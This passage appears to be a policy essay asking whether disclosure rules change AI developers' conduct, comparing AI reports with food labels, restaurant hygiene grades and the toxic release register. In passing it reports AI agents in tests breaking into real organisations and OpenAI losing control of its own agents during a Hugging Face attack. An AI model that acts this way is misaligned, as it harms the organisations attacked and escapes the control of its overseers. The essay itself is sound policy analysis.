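The scores for individual topics suggest a more direct explanation. Large companies have the staff to write detailed policies, which earn points for use, but they keep private the information about data and computing that would earn points for resources. Anthropic, for example, earned every available point on its acceptable use policy and none on computing.

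The members are similar partly in what they withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 indicators, the most of any pair among the five. Both earned the point on 33 of these, and neither did on the other 52.

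## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

IBM gained 31 points on the transparency index in a year. A company can earn points like these by answering more questions, without changing how it trains or tests its models. Supporters of disclosure usually hope for more than better documents. They expect a company to behave more carefully if it has to tell outsiders what it does. Their argument has five premises:

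1. The company publishes the information.
2. The information is true.
3. Someone who matters to the company can understand it.
4. That person acts on it.
5. The company changes its conduct as a result.

Modest doubts about each premise add up. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

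Disclosure can occasionally change what a company does even if nobody reads the report, because the staff who write it have to collect facts that nobody had put together before and may find problems. For example, Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while it was gathering transcripts for METR.

### Food labels

Advocates often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues also think the comparison is apt, but because of a flaw in American food labels that they call an "enforcement gap". The law requires companies to disclose more information than anyone makes sure is accurate.

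In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, though that figure does not show how large the errors were. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels, but injunctions are just one of its tools. Vitamin claims are easier to check than claims about training data, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food but cannot yet work out from a finished model what its developer trained it on.

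Private lawsuits have not made up for the lack of public enforcement. US federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over a false label. The juice company POM Wonderful won a Supreme Court ruling that it could sue Coca-Cola over claims about pomegranate juice, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola. Regulators also investigated POM's own health claims. AI developers may be even more reluctant to challenge one another, because most of them are vague about the same things.

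Shen and colleagues also describe an "outcome gap" (also called an "impact gap") between accurate disclosure and a change in what companies do. One reason for the gap is that readers may not understand the information. American home loans come with 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do little to curb predatory lending. Customers may also have no alternative. If every model that writes good news articles had to be trained on copyrighted text, a customer who objected could only stop using such models. A few developers, such as Pleias, do train on openly licensed text, so whether a customer has an alternative depends on what they need.

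Even when companies respond to disclosure requirements, they may do so in unhelpful ways. After American food companies were required to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company was less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. This left people with the allergy fewer products to choose from. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources, or state that its data "may include" personal information, without telling readers anything useful.

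### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but customers had not seen the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants to find out what changed.

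Before restaurants had letter grades for hygiene, their revenue did not depend on their hygiene scores. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. Admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% relative to the rest of California.

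Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited that fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified. But the effect disappeared when the paper extended the hospital data from five years to 26. One of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit Southern California before grading began, and cases were already falling. Jin and Leslie's method produced almost the same "effect" in Southern California counties that had not changed their grading rules.

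Replying in the same issue, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but noted that it was still pronounced against central and northern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but the outbreak is a better explanation, because hospital admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994.

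Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that customers paid attention to the grades and that restaurants' scores improved. There is also some evidence of health benefits elsewhere. Firestone and Hedberg (2018) found in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* that after New York City introduced letter grades, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. This study also compared one city with its surroundings, so another change in the city could have contributed.

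*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp, found that posting San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review site reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A plain warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. The city had already collected the scores, so the improvement came from showing them to people who were choosing where to eat.

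### The register of toxic releases

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals to a register called the Toxics Release Inventory. The law behind the register does not require them to release less. Reported releases still fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people concluded that publicity had worked without regulation.

There is some evidence that disclosure changes what companies do. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose share prices fell most when their releases became public later cut emissions more than others in their industry. House buyers seem to have paid attention as well. When power plants and some other industries joined the register in 1998, median house prices in affected areas fell by 2–3%, according to *Toxic Assets*.

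Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that oil refineries did become cleaner, but that much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants. For example, equipment that a refinery installs to meet a legal limit on one pollutant may also reduce its releases of a toxic chemical. Bui also found that earlier studies of share prices had wrongly treated companies' price movements as independent, although the government released every company's data on the same day. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices.

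Disclosure may still have contributed. Refineries emitted fewer toxics for their size in states with stricter rules on toxics, such as reduction targets. Bui thinks disclosure most likely led to cleaner refineries through state and local governments, which used the data to regulate. This route depends on officials acting on the data, rather than shoppers or investors.

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, is more sceptical and attributes most of the reported reductions to "paper changes", such as sending waste to another company instead of releasing it on site. Early checks found that true releases could be up to 2.5 times the reported amount. The article may go too far in concluding that the register has not changed companies' behaviour, since Bui found real reductions at refineries and that disclosure played some role. But both found that information worked best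 when it was tied to legal consequences.

### What the better results had in common

Restaurant grades have the best record of these three kinds of disclosure, partly because customers could understand a letter grade at a glance and, if they didn't like it, eat somewhere else that evening. Another reason is that an inspector, not the restaurant, assigned the grade.

| Disclosure | Simple measure | Ready alternative | Outside inspector |
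|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grade | Yes, one letter | Another restaurant | The county health department |
| Toxic release report | Partly: quantities, but not how dangerous they are | None for neighbours, unless they move | Very limited (one quality survey covered about 50 plants) |
| EU training data summary | No | A few models trained on open or licensed data | The AI Office, which can demand more information |
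| System card | No | Other models, though their tests are hard to compare | Outside testers, usually with the developer's permission |

Disclosure may work less well when it is even slightly harder to understand. *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* found fewer outbreaks where inspectors gave restaurants letter grades, but more where they gave numerical scores. The researchers suggest that customers find numbers harder to interpret. This evidence is weak because the survey had few responses and places that choose numerical scores may differ in other ways.

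A simple grade also gives companies a target. Leslie warned that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were wrong for them (Stanford GSB, 2005). Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. AI developers could similarly choose tests their models pass easily. A letter grade for AI safety would therefore need an inspector to choose the tests, and there is no agreement yet on what those tests should be.

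Disclosure is less useful when it is voluntary. In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could choose whether to have their grades posted online, and did so after only 58% of inspections. The better A-grade restaurants were less likely to post than the weaker ones. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues think the best restaurants withheld their grades partly to show that they did not need them. An AI company's silence is equally hard to interpret, because the company may be hiding a bad result or may see no benefit in publishing a good one.

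### What has changed at AI companies

The evidence from AI is strongest for the first premise and weakest for the last.

| Premise | Evidence from AI | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes | Good: most large developers published EU data summaries by the time they could be fined | Restaurants often stayed silent when they had a choice |
| The information is true | Very little, because outsiders can rarely check | Many food labels and toxic release reports were wrong |
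| Someone can understand it | Mostly negative: the EU summaries got low grades for usefulness | Good for simple restaurant grades |
| That person acts | Some: regulators and a competitor responded to accounts of incidents | Good for diners, mixed for investors and house buyers |
| The company changes its conduct | One fairly clear case, described below | Some for restaurants, disputed for toxic releases |

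The EU summaries are close to a natural experiment on what makes companies publish. Most large developers published theirs only in the months before the AI Office could fine them. The form and the duty to publish had not changed, so the prospect of enforcement is the obvious explanation. But in August the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent.

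The Lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations, but motive is hard to prove from the documents. There is no public evidence that having to write a summary led any developer to drop a data source, respect more opt-outs or filter its data more carefully. Some may have done so, but the summaries would not show it, because readers have nothing earlier to compare them with.

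The transparency index had a quicker effect on publication, but the effect did not last. Companies released new information for the 2024 edition, and some set up internal processes to prepare it. That year, AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10^23 computing operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Wan and colleagues note that it disclosed neither figure in 2025, although it was one of the three highest scorers. An index can embarrass a company but cannot require it to repeat a disclosure. The 2024 figures also did not show whether AI21 Labs had tried to use less energy.

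Accounts of incidents have had more effect on conduct. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to search its own test records and warn the organisations its models had broken into. This is the clearest example in AI of disclosure changing what a company does. Anthropic had the expertise to understand the report and the records to look for the same problem, and it knew that regulators and journalists might soon ask about it.

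Regulators have also acted, but with fewer results so far. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests for information covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny. These requests concern conduct rather than paperwork, but the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, Stanciuc reports.

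OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. It probably would have done so even if it had published nothing, because it had just lost control of its own agents and Hugging Face had gone to the police. Disclosure may have made the changes faster or more thorough, but nobody can tell from one company's history.

### Finding out whether disclosure was the cause

Jin and Leslie's basic method, known as difference-in-differences, could help here. It compares the change in a group that has to disclose with the change over the same period in a group that doesn't. Suppose an outside tester tries the same set of attacks on many companies' models before and after a disclosure law. Among companies covered by the law, the share of attacks that succeed falls from 20% to 8%. Among the others, it falls from 20% to 15%. The estimated effect is

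(8 − 20) − (15 − 20) = −7 percentage points.

Looking only at the covered companies would suggest an improvement of 12 points, but 5 of those would probably have happened anyway.

A study of whether disclosure makes AI companies safer has to measure safety directly. If it relied on companies' own reports, a change in how they wrote the reports could look like a change in safety, just as changes in reporting looked like changes in toxic releases. The study also needs data from before the disclosure law. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so researchers can never fully establish what the toxic release register changed.

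The effect of disclosure is harder to measure for AI companies than for restaurants. Los Angeles County had thousands of restaurants, and its cities made hygiene grades mandatory at different times, so researchers could compare restaurants under different rules. Only a handful of companies train the most powerful AI models, and they sell them everywhere. New York's law will take effect a year after California's, but it will cover largely the same developers, who are already publishing safety frameworks. Companies too small to be covered by these laws also make a poor comparison group, because they have less capable models and smaller safety teams.

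A change in a law's details would be easier to study. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel used the addition of hundreds of chemicals to the toxic release list to see which factories improved fastest, and found that factories close to their company's headquarters were among them. Regulators could similarly add a few topics to a disclosure form and see whether companies improved more on those than on comparable topics left off the form.

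Random audits would be better still. The AI Office could randomly select a third of training data summaries, check them against the developers' records, and later compare the accuracy of the next summaries from the audited companies and all the others. This would test whether checking makes companies more truthful, and would also catch some false statements. A clear answer might take several years because there are so few developers. The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, will not be random, but outside testers can collect data throughout 2027 to compare with results after the audits begin.

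### Lawsuits that punish candour

A developer that describes its training data truthfully may give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue. Shen and colleagues argue that breaking the disclosure law can be rational, because the penalty for not disclosing is much smaller than the cost of a copyright suit.

California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state would probably enforce AB 2013, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Suppose candour could lead to a settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion. For a single violation, silence would be cheaper if disclosure raised the chance of that settlement by more than

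$2,500 / $1,500,000,000 ≈ 1 in 600,000.

A court could count many violations, and a company would also have to consider its reputation. But even with a fine of $15 million, the EU maximum for a company with $500 million in turnover, the figure would be only 1 in 100.

Private lawsuits under AB 2013 would do little to change this calculation. A plaintiff must have lost money because the company failed to disclose something, not just because it used their work. Plaintiffs can recover what they lost or ask for a court order, but they cannot collect the penalties. An author with a good case would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

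Shen and colleagues recommend penalties proportional to the scale of the violation, and a main agency with the money to enforce them. This is a good approach for training data. If a company used pirated books, a lawsuit from their authors is a legitimate result of disclosure, and protecting the company from it would defeat much of the purpose of disclosing.

The public benefits when a company looks hard for its own safety failures, but California's case against OpenAI could discourage other developers from doing so. Mandatory, confidential reports to a regulator reduce that risk, because a company cannot avoid scrutiny by staying quiet and does not have to make its failures public. They do not eliminate the risk, because the regulator itself may sue. Lawmakers could reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and accurately, while keeping the full penalty for concealment.

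### Staff time and secrets

Reporting to the toxic release register is cheap for companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2002 that each report cost about $1,100 and took just under 20 hours. A 70-page system card must cost far more, but most of the money probably goes to running the tests, which a responsible developer would do anyway.

Small developers have a stronger complaint because they have fewer people to fill in forms. The usual reply is to exempt them, as SB 53 does for most of its duties, or to provide a standard template, as the EU does. Several small developers completed the EU template before the largest ones did.

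Checking disclosures can cost more than making them. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, which increased its food safety budget by about 19%. Shen and colleagues warn that policing disclosure can take inspectors away from more serious offences. A government could save money by requiring AI companies to publish reports without hiring anyone to read them, but it would be leaving out the checking, which matters most.

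Disclosure can also help competitors and attackers. Bui notes that even toxic release data might let a rival work out how efficient a factory is. The best response is to give sensitive details only to a regulator or an evaluator, as the EU does with model documentation. If the toxic release register worked because officials read it, a confidential report could have much the same effect, provided that officials understand it and have the power to act. The public would still need enough information to judge whether officials had acted.

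### Disclosure in place of rules

Some critics think disclosure can make things worse by taking the place of stronger regulation. Companies accept disclosure more readily than limits on what they can do, and politicians of all parties can support it. Shen and colleagues cite the argument that "transparency-washing" serves technology companies by creating an illusion of change. Under a law that requires only disclosure, a developer could publish a long account of a dangerous model and still release the model legally.

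The history of SB 53 gives this objection some force, since lawmakers removed its audit requirement and kept the publishing duties. The history of the toxic release register also supports it. The register's apparent success encouraged states to pass more disclosure laws, and by 2004 about 35 states had such a law. If Bui is right, ordinary pollution limits deserved much of the credit for that success, and people who praised disclosure were underestimating them.

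The best reply is in the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, by Ziosi and others, which treats disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later rules, so SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

Disclosure has not stopped stronger measures so far. Illinois has added audits, and Governor Newsom has proposed baseline safety standards. But Newsom made his proposal after AI agents had broken into real companies, and it is impossible to say how much the published frameworks and reports contributed. Refineries were cleaner in states that used toxic release data to set reduction targets. The equivalent for AI would be a limit, such as a minimum standard for containing agents during tests, with its strictness based on companies' incident reports.
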